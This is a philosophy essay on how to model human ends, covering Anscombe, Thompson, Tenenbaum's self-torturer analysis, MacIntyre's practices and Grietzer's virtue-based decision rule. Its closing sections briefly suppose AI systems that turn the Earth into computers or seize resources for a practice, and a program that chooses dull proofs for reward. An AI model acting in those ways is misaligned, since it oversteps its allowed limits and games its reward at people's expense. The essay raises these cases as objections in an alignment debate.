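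Much of this work descends from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which picks out intentional actions with a "Why?" question that asks for the agent's reason. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is pumping water, then that he is filling the tank of a house, and then that he is poisoning the people inside because he hopes to bring down a regime. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer to such a question is often a further description of the same action. In this case, the man pumps water by moving his arm, so both descriptions apply to what he is doing at the same time.

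Anscombe also holds that the man can't be pumping in order to fill the tank if he accepts that pumping won't fill it. We can apply the same condition to the pianist, who usually feels calmer after playing. If she becomes convinced that playing won't calm her tonight and she keeps playing, she isn't playing in order to calm down.

Anscombe rejects an argument that everything a person does must serve one final end, but thinks we can understand an action only if it has a point as a whole. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes the requirement that a person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". The person may be wrong that the thing is pleasant or healthy, for example, but pleasure and health must be real forms of good. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains that an answer that names such a good is supposed to make it pointless or impossible to ask "Why?"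 again.

The pianist might answer that the slow movement is beautiful. A modeller shouldn't list beauty as a goal that playing the sonata serves, because she isn't describing a further thing she is doing or an effect of her playing. But if Anscombe is right, a model that records only how much she wants to play leaves out what makes her desire intelligible.

### Vogler's calculative view

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Candace Vogler bases a theory of reasons on the same question. On her *calculative* view, whenever (or almost whenever) we have a reason to do something, we have a reason that shows it to be a step towards the end of a larger action or a part of that action. A cook making a persimmon and hazelnut salad chops the nuts, slices three persimmons, adds watercress, tosses everything in the dressing and stops. He would have no such reason to carry on chopping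 nuts after that.

The calculative view fits the pianist's evening well because the slow movement is part of the sonata. The research mathematician is harder to fit because doing mathematics well has no last step. A proof she finishes today is part of the mathematics she is doing, but it brings her no closer to having finished mathematics. Only the second half of Vogler's formula, about being part of an end, therefore applies to her.

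Vogler allows for reasons that are not calculative. These reasons organise and adjust what we do, so they need an action with steps, but an action can have steps without them. She concludes that they are optional, and that someone can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. The woman at her friend's door has a calculative reason to go in, because she has a question to ask, and knocking slows her down. On Vogler's view, a visitor who barged in to ask the same question might be rude but need not be irrational. Even if a modeller accepts this, the model must include the woman's respect for her friend, because that is her reason for waiting.

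### Thompson on chopping nuts

Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) goes further and questions whether "I want to" names a mental state at all. Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, sets out much of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone asks a cook why he is chopping nuts, and he says, "I'm making a salad." This explains one action by another and doesn't mention a desire. Thompson calls it a *naive* explanation.
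2. The action that does the explaining has to be in progress. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason, but "because I walked to school" doesn't.
3. An action can be in progress even if the agent never completes it. If the phone rang and the cook gave up, it is still true that he was making a salad. It can also be in progress while nothing is happening, as when we say that a man is organising the peasants although he is taking a nap.
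4. Now imagine a society in which people give only naive explanations. A gardener who is digging today and will plant tomatoes tomorrow has to say, "I'm digging because I'm planting tomatoes." This could easily confuse her neighbours, who can't see any tomatoes.
5. To avoid the confusion, people start to say "I'm going to plant tomatoes" when they are about to begin, "I intend to" when they are still planning, and "I want to" when they haven't even planned.
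6. "I'm digging because I want to plant tomatoes" therefore does the same job as the naive explanation. It places the digging within a larger action and indicates how far along that action is. We have no need to treat the want as a separate state that causes the digging.

Thompson also appeals to the grammar of "I want *to walk* to school". If a desire were an attitude to a proposition, we should be able to restate this as "I want that I am walking to school", but that sounds as though the speaker doesn't mind whether they arrive. This supports the older view that an end can be an action.

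His account also handles interruptions well. When the pianist answers the phone halfway through the slow movement, she is still in the middle of playing the sonata, which explains why she goes back to it. A BDI agent that suspends its goal during the call represents this quite well.

### The belief-desire theorist's reply

The obvious reply is that people act for reasons even when they aren't doing what they think they are doing. Speaks (*Naive and sophisticated action theories*, 2009) gives the example of someone who fetches a knife to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, not knowing that there is no jelly. If he isn't really making a sandwich, making one can't be why he fetches the knife. But he still has a reason, and it seems to be the same one he would have had if there had been jelly. His desire for a sandwich explains why he fetches the knife in both cases.

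Thompson answers that this argument would prove too much. If all the knives were dirty, the man wouldn't be fetching a knife either, so by the same reasoning we would only ever have reasons to *try* to do things. As Speaks says, this may show that the argument has gone wrong without showing where.

In a harder case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. He can no longer do what he set out to do, and it is hard to explain how his steps are directed at it without mentioning his intention. Bianchin (2015), in *Intentions and Intentionality*, points out that a tree may lean because it is falling, though trees don't act. If a process can explain its parts even where nobody is acting, something else must make a walk to school intentional. Bianchin thinks the walk is intentional because the walker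 represents getting there as a goal.

These are good objections. Thompson describes how talk of wanting could have developed, but the people in his story might have had desires before they had a word for them. His first step still matters to modellers, because "I'm making a salad" is a good reason for chopping nuts. If a modeller translates that reason into a desire, the translation should preserve the relation between the two actions. Davidson's formula can do this, since the cook may favour making a salad and believe that chopping nuts is part of making one.

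Hurley (2009), reviewing *Life and Action*, worries about the last action in a chain of explanations. Making a salad explains the chopping, and perhaps giving a dinner party explains making the salad, but each action makes sense only if the next one does. Anscombe's demand that the agent say what the point is therefore arises at the last action. "I'm playing the sonata" explains why the pianist is playing the slow movement, but not what she finds worthwhile in the sonata.

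### Pursuing an end

Sergio Tenenbaum also starts from actions in progress, but he asks what makes them rational. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) takes as basic the pursuit of an end over time, whereas decision theory takes preferences as basic and other theories take desires or intentions. Most ends are also *indeterminate*, meaning that they leave open some of what would count as achieving them. Someone writing a book, for instance, may not have decided how long or how good it has to be.

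In one of his examples, a man baking a cake whips the eggs and then stops to listen to the radio. If he listens for too long, the eggs will be ruined. But no single extra millisecond of radio seems to make the difference between an acceptable cake and an unacceptable one, since he hasn't settled how good the cake must be or exactly when it must be ready. He may prefer another millisecond of radio at every moment, and if he always acts on that preference, he will never bake the cake.

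Tenenbaum concludes that the man's end permits him to go back to the cake at moments when he would rather keep listening, and requires him to do so often enough to make an acceptable cake. Because he need not do so at any particular moment, he can be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any one moment.

By contrast, Tenenbaum thinks that people fall short too easily under a theory of maximising. For example, a passenger daydreams all the way to work on the subway. At every moment he could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had greater utility, he fell short of the theory's ideal, even though he travelled to work perfectly well.

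### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) makes the problem with momentary preferences much sharper. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Each week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next.

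Each week she compares staying where she is with going up one. The two settings feel the same to her, and the higher one comes with $10,000, so she prefers it. After 1,000 weeks she has $10 million and is in so much pain that, as White (2017) notes, she would give all of it back to switch off the device. If ≺ means "is worse than", her preferences are

0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 999 ≺ 1,000 ≺ 0

These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. A decision theorist can call her irrational, but Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find this unsatisfying because her preferences seem so ordinary. Most of us would take a large sum for a barely noticeable increase in pain, and most of us wouldn't accept a life of agony for any sum.

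On their solution, she has two indeterminate ends, making a decent amount of money and living relatively free of pain, and she has to achieve both acceptably. She would fail if she refused the first offer or went on to setting 1,000, but she could succeed by stopping at any of many settings in between. Her end of avoiding pain permits her to stop at one of these, even though she would prefer the next $10,000. If she goes all the way, she has been irrational, but there need not be a particular week in which she made her mistake.

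Tenenbaum and Raffman think any solution must treat a single offer differently from a series. Suppose Barry's chronic back pain is already as bad as the woman's pain at the setting where she stops. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make his pain undetectably worse. Surely he may accept, because no further injections will follow and this one doesn't threaten his end of living without much pain.

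### Choosing a plan

Quinn thought that the woman should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. Bratman's account of plans supports this. If she has planned to stop at 25 and is tempted to go on, Bratman thinks she can reasonably expect that if she abandons her plan, she will continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect this. She knows that 1,000 would be terrible, and nobody else is turning the dial. If she goes to 26 and stops, she is richer than she planned to be and feels no worse. It is hard to see what was irrational about that. A plan may be a wise precaution for someone who doesn't trust herself, but that doesn't make it rationally required.

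### Ranking the settings together

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends decision theory by ranking all the settings at once. In his illustration, each payment is worth 5, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting:

| Setting | Money | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | −13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | −17.5 | 32.5 |
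| 11 | 55 | −23.3 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 80 | −97.3 | −17.3 |

The woman should stop at 10. Not every step is worth taking. Elson thinks we find this hard to believe because real preferences are vague, so we can't say which step is the first bad one. He compares the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. He advises stopping somewhere in the borderline region. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague.

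Elson's answer works well if each step hurts slightly more than the last. He admits that steps nobody can feel are a problem for every view, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the woman could detect the differences statistically. If she tried each setting many times, she might call one "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now.

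They also describe a case in which the steps don't get any worse. Suppose that each cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a cancer worth −8,000. The expected harm is 0.8, so she should smoke it. If the pleasure never fades, the same is true of every later cigarette. By the time she has smoked 10,000, her chance of cancer is about 63 per cent. It seems reasonable to smoke a few and then stop, but if she maximises expected utility and her preferences don't change, she must either smoke every time or never start. Elson's solution doesn't help here, because the trade-off never gets worse. A decision theorist can insist that stopping after a few would be a mistake, but that is much harder to believe than that the woman with the dial should stop turning it.

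### The pianist's year

The pianist's evenings are similar. She wants music to be a serious part of her life, and she loves playing once she has started. But at eight o'clock she would usually rather watch television, and missing one evening won't make her any less of a musician. According to a model that compares only playing tonight with watching television tonight, she would leave the piano shut all year, even if she would hate to live without music.

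She could plan to play on Mondays and Thursdays, which would probably work. But if she plays on a Tuesday because she had a headache on Monday, she breaks her plan without failing in her end. Tenenbaum calls such timetables *intermediate policies*. We need them because we are imperfect at fitting long pursuits into our days, a skill he calls practical judgement. A modeller who represented the timetable as the player's end would mistake an aid to playing for what she cares about.

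She would also play the piano if she ranked whole histories. Let n be the number of evenings she plays this year, and let the year be worth 2n − n²/100. A year without playing is worth 0. The best year has 100 evenings of playing and is worth 100, while 99 or 101 evenings would be worth 99.99. Nobody's love of music is that exact, but Elson could make the function vague, so that any number from about 80 to 120 was borderline best. His advice would then be almost the same as Tenenbaum's.

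The ranking captures her reason less well. She is playing tonight because she plays the piano, and tonight is part of that, just as chopping nuts is part of making a salad. She isn't doing it to improve the year's total. A belief-desire theorist can represent this by giving her a lasting desire to make music part of her life and a belief that playing tonight is part of doing so. The model then has to let her act on that desire on enough evenings, even when she would choose television in a direct comparison.

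Any acceptable result satisfies Tenenbaum's requirement, which may seem too lax for someone who loves music. He replies that ends have their own standards. Someone who can build a house from straw, sticks or bricks should use bricks if nothing else is at stake, even if a straw house would be acceptable. Similarly, a pianist choosing between two fingerings has reason to use the one that makes the melody clearer, because she is trying to play the piece well.

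Tenenbaum's theory gives less help when ends conflict. He imagines someone who has devoted her life to singing and then discovers marathon running. When she tries to sing on a training run, she does both badly. She can't sing as much as possible and also be as good a runner as possible, so she has to revise at least one end. The theory doesn't determine which one or by how much, and he thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should leave that to her. Someone who wanted to predict how often she will sing next year would still need to know how she ranks the two.

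## Checking practices whose ends and means support each other

Unlike the pianist, who could play alone for years, the research mathematician works within an activity that other people started and will continue after her. Mathematics is a *practice*, a shared activity with its own standards for doing it well, and those standards change as people try to meet them. A good proof is often a means to further good proofs, so it is hard to separate her means from her end.

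### Goods internal to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but loves candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The child plays to win, but has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands, because cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose in playing.

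Candy and the money and prestige that adults can win are *external* to chess, because there are always other ways to get them. The skill and imagination are *internal*, because nobody can have them without playing chess or a very similar game. We can describe these internal goods only by talking about such games, and MacIntyre thinks people without experience of playing can't judge the goods.

The distinction between internal and external goods differs from the one between final and instrumental goods. A miser who plays chess for prize money may value the money for its own sake, even though it is external to the game. An internal good can also be a product. *Missing the point?* (2026) explains that for MacIntyre the internal goods of portrait painting include excellent portraits as well as the painter's way of life.

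A belief-desire model can easily include the child's new desire to play chess well and a constitutive belief that cheating isn't playing well. But a modeller who has never played chess can write down that desire without being able to tell which games would satisfy it. The programmer who had no test for good piano playing had the same problem.

Talbot Brewer thinks the difficulty goes deeper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an example adapted from his work, two friends take a motorcycle trip to Las Vegas, and a few years later they shop together for their gardens. Part of being friends is coming to understand what the friendship is about, so they couldn't have listed these activities at the start. On the standard view, a desire has a fixed proposition as its content. Brewer opposes this view, arguing that no fixed proposition could capture what moves the friends. He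 adds that they are already friends, so their friendship isn't a future state for them to bring about.

The last point is right, but it counts only against desires for future states. The argument about fixed content is weaker. People wanted water long before they knew any chemistry, and learning what water is didn't give them a different desire. The mathematician can likewise have one lasting desire to do mathematics well while her beliefs about what that involves improve, even though she can't give a modeller a finished description of it.

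### Actions that exist only within practices

John Rawls pointed out in 1955 that practices make some actions possible. You can't hit a foul unless you are playing baseball, however you swing the bat. Practices also supply reasons. A squash player whose opponent's head is in the way should call a let, which stops the rally so that they can replay the point, even though hitting the opponent with the ball would win it.

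A model that described the squash player only as moving her arms and legs couldn't include calling a let. That is easy to add because squash has published rules. Mathematics is harder to model. Marks on paper count as a proof partly because of standards that mathematicians share, but there is no rule book for which proofs are worth admiring.

Tamar Schapiro extends Rawls's idea to all actions, which she treats as moves in one general practice that nobody can leave. A modeller doesn't need to go that far. Rawls himself thought practices define relatively few moral actions. The woman at her friend's door relies on a convention about knocking, but her friend could have wanted to be left alone even if there were no such convention.

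### How good mathematics leads to more of it

Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) gives an open-ended list of 21 qualities of good mathematics, including rigour, beauty, depth and usefulness. He thinks a field can suffer if it pursues only one or two of them. For example, it might keep finding shorter proofs of classical results but never discover anything new. The importance of each quality depends on the state of the field, so a utility function with fixed weights would soon be out of date.

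Tao also observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. His main example is Szemerédi's theorem about sequences of whole numbers with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Szemerédi proved that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains such sequences of every length. Erdős and Turán had conjectured this partly because they wanted to know whether the prime numbers contain such sequences. Szemerédi's proof was very intricate, but it included a method of approximating huge networks by simpler ones, which turned out to have many other uses. Furstenberg later found a completely different proof by relating the problem to one about systems that change over time, and Gowers found another using Fourier analysis. Ben Green and Tao then combined ideas from several of these approaches to prove that the primes contain such sequences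 of every length.

Green and Tao also used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue more generally that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. They describe Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can reveal whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs. It would delight somebody who only wanted to know which statements are true, but a research mathematician would lose much of what she works for, as the pianist would if we moved her straight to the last bar.

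### Promoting something in its own way

Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient uses Tao's account to argue that rational people don't have final goals but align their actions to practices. Grietzer describes practices as networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that sustain and develop themselves. A mathematician, for example, wants to do excellent mathematics, which is partly mathematics that builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more. Grietzer doesn't offer this as a full definition of excellent mathematics, because different things can share the tendency to sustain themselves, as a healthy tiger and a healthy human do.

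Grietzer takes the discovery that a whole supports its parts as evidence that the whole is worth caring about. People who defend quantum physics by mentioning its applications, for example, needn't think it is valuable only for those applications. He thinks we get this backwards when we conclude, as we tend to, that only the parts matter in themselves. On that reasoning, one could say that the mathematician's real goal is a large total of elegant proofs and strong theorems, and that her sense that an idea is "on to something" is a useful guide to getting them.

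This is a plausible account of how people defend what they love, but it claims more than Tao does. Tao calls the idea of a single underlying notion of good mathematics a "tentative conjecture", and some of his reasons for caring about the larger story concern its long-term benefits. The claim that rational people have no goals is also too strong if an end can be an action. The mathematician has an end, but it isn't an outcome we could evaluate separately from what she does.

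Grietzer's formula for valuing something is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty tries to make herself and others more honest, using only honest means. Grietzer supports the formula by comparing two communities of scientists. In one, people try to spread what they believe to be the truth mainly by submitting research. In the other, they also use fraud, threats and bribes whenever these seem likely to help. The first community can correct a mistaken researcher much more easily than the second can.

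The formula works only if excellent work reliably leads to further excellent work, and does so about as well as anything else one could do within the practice. Grietzer calls this the *material efficacy condition*. For example, an actor can start at a regional theatre, act well, attract better directors and learn from them. If the only way to become a great actor were to become US President first and then use that fame to get parts, acting well wouldn't be a good way to promote good acting.

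Grietzer even claims that "mathematical excellence" refers to something only if mathematics meets this condition. That seems doubtful as a general claim about excellence, since the last person to know a dying craft can do superb work that no one builds on. The condition better explains why some practices last and keep improving than what makes a particular piece of work good.

### The decision rule

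Grietzer turns the formula into a decision rule for qualities such as honesty and kindness, which can apply to anything a person does. The rule adds two numbers. One is a bounded utility for how honest the present act is, and the other is a more tightly bounded utility for how much honesty to expect from the agent's later acts. He gives no figures, but suppose we score the present act's honesty q from 0 to 10, add up the expected scores of all her later acts to get F, and cap F/100 at 3:

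score = min(q, 10) + min(F/100, 3)

The mathematician wants to edit a leading journal, where she would make many honest decisions about other people's work. She could write a completely candid application. She could spread lies about her main rival, which would almost certainly get her the job. Or she could be slightly less candid, leaving a failed project out of her application and mentioning it only if somebody asks.

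| Act | Honesty now (q) | Expected later honesty (F) | Simple total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid application | 9 | 200 | 209 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Lies about her rival | 2 | 10,000 | 10,002 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Slightly less candid application | 8.5 | 300 | 308.5 | 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 |

If she simply added everything up, she would lie about her rival. Under the rule, later honesty can never be worth more than 3 points, so it can't make up for that lie. But she can still give up half a point of candour now for a better chance of getting the job. This seems close to how a sensible honest person behaves, and it is more flexible than always requiring full candour.

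The rule depends heavily on how we score the present act. Suppose she could hire somebody to spread the lies for her, and we gave the hiring 8.5 because she says nothing false herself. Its total would be 8.5 + 3 = 11.5, which beats the candid application. Grietzer would presumably score the hiring much lower, since honest people don't arrange for others to lie. That is surely right, but it means that most of what we know about honesty goes into the scores rather than the formula.

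### Has a utility function represented the end after all?

Grietzer's rule is close to a utility function, as an economist might point out, because it assigns numbers to acts and selects the highest. It isn't quite one because it caps the *expected* amount of later honesty, which can break the independence axiom. For example, two acts with q = 9 and later totals of 300 and 400 both score 12. If each later total has an even chance of coming about and is otherwise 0, the expected totals are 150 and 200, so the acts score 10.5 and 11. Adding the same chance of failure to both acts turns a tie into a preference. We can fix this minor problem by capping each possible total before averaging.

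More importantly, Grietzer concedes that we can describe people who follow practices as maximising expected utility, though he thinks the utility functions look unnatural. When he denies that they are consequentialists, he means that they don't judge an outcome's value separately from what they do to bring it about. His rule fits this description because it gives the present act its own score. Tomorrow, another act will be the present one, so she will need a new utility function, as Abe did to keep his promises.

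Grietzer's main answer is that totals such as "overall philosophical excellence" lose their meaning outside the practice. Suppose we think Aristotle's work is among the best philosophy ever written. Should we fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce classical Greek philosophy? If not, should we discount the copies, or give extra value to traditions that last longer? He thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher never needs to answer them. She only needs to compare the ways her own work might affect her tradition.

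This is a good reason not to treat the total as what she wants. It also makes it hard to give her the complete preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, since she may have no view about universes full of Greek philosophers. But a modeller can leave such comparisons out, or use several utility functions that rank the options differently. So the answer doesn't prevent the modeller from matching her choices in the situations she actually faces.

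Matching her reasons is more difficult. The mathematician writes a candid application because the editors ought to know what she has done, which is a different reason from "it scores 11". A modeller could cite her reason to explain why the act gets 9 for honesty. To match her deliberation, the model would also have to let her work change the scale. After Furstenberg's proof, mathematicians had reason to look for other connections between whole numbers and changing systems, and a scale fixed before the proof might have given such work a low score.

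### Is a virtue a motive or a policy?

Some critics deny that a virtue can guide an agent in the way Grietzer suggests, because they think a virtue is a *policy*, a pattern of behaviour that some motive produces, and not a motive itself. On this view, a programmer building a loyal friend would have to foresee each situation and write code for it. A chess program can find moves in positions that nobody foresaw, using a few numbers for the value of its pieces, because it works out what its moves will lead to. The critics see no comparable method for turning intelligence into loyalty.

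Grietzer's rule is such a method, at least in outline. The agent predicts what each act would lead to, scores the options and picks the best, so better predictions should help it be more honest. The critics are right that somebody has to supply the scores. Grietzer suggests that a language model could learn to rate acts, and that human experts could check whether later versions rate them better. The formula can't establish whether such ratings would hold up in unfamiliar situations, which is an empirical question.

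The claim that virtues are only policies is less convincing when applied to people. Aristotle's citizen-soldiers may stand their ground in the same battles as brave men, but they do it for honour or to avoid penalties. Even if two people would act alike in every possible situation, one might tell the truth because others need to know it and the other because he takes pride in never lying.

A commenter on the forum post *Aligning to Virtues* raises a different worry. We want the head of an aviation authority to prevent crashes, the commenter says, and an admirably honest official who doesn't think hard about consequences could be a disaster. An honest official can think about consequences, but Grietzer's rule for honesty counts only honesty, so it scores a truthful report the same whether or not the report saves a plane. A model of a good official would also need to include her concern for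 the passengers.

### Can machines have practices?

Grietzer hopes that AI systems could also follow practices. Critics reply that machines may have no practices of their own. If a machine by nature optimises, "promote x x-ingly" becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which is empty. Giving machines human virtues would then impose an outside standard on them, something Grietzer warns against doing to science.

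The objection shows that we can't derive honesty or kindness from the idea of a machine. But Grietzer also allows for AI systems that take part in *human* practices, so he doesn't need to find a practice that belongs to machines alone. Such a system could learn a practice it didn't start with, as the child in MacIntyre's example learns chess.

Whether an AI system can take part in mathematics is more controversial. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, say that AI is separating the ability to prove theorems from the reasoning that people need to discover and understand proofs. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice, and that AI can state new truths while adding almost nothing to our understanding. But a definition can't settle the matter. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) says that good proofs reveal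 connections and, at their best, introduce ideas that lead to further discoveries. A machine's proof plays this role too if mathematicians learn from it and build on it.

That still wouldn't show that the machine had the mathematician's end. A program rewarded only for the number of theorems it proved might produce a beautiful and fruitful proof, as the child playing for candy might produce a beautiful game. We could tell the difference by seeing what the program does when a dull proof would earn the same reward with less work. In any case, doubts about machines don't count against a model of the human mathematician.

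### What counts as doing mathematics

Grietzer himself raises the remaining objection, which is that it isn't clear which actions count as doing mathematics. The mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for papers or turn the whole Earth into computers.

The answer matters because she would never eat if she followed a rule that scored everything she did as mathematics. Having lunch is worth 0 as mathematics and gains at most 3 for making more good work possible later, while working on a good proof scores at least 8. Honesty doesn't have this problem, since having lunch can be perfectly honest.

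Grietzer therefore distinguishes a practice from the *support practices* that maintain it, such as raising money, teaching and building offices. He imagines a billionaire who promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. Judged as mathematics, the long division might score 1 + 3 = 4, and she would turn the money down to spend the afternoon on good mathematics, but judged as fundraising it is an extraordinary success. She should obviously do the long division, but she can't use the rule for mathematics to decide when to stop doing mathematics and start raising money.

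Practices whose ends and means support each other need limits too. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars could help one couple more by taking over the Earth's resources. Grietzer proposes that general virtues such as kindness, honesty and respect should govern how we carry out every practice. This is sensible and fits people well. The mathematician can decide not to steal computing time from a colleague without asking whether stealing is part of mathematics. But then some of the limits on what she will do for mathematics come from outside it, so a modeller has to represent her respect for her colleague separately.
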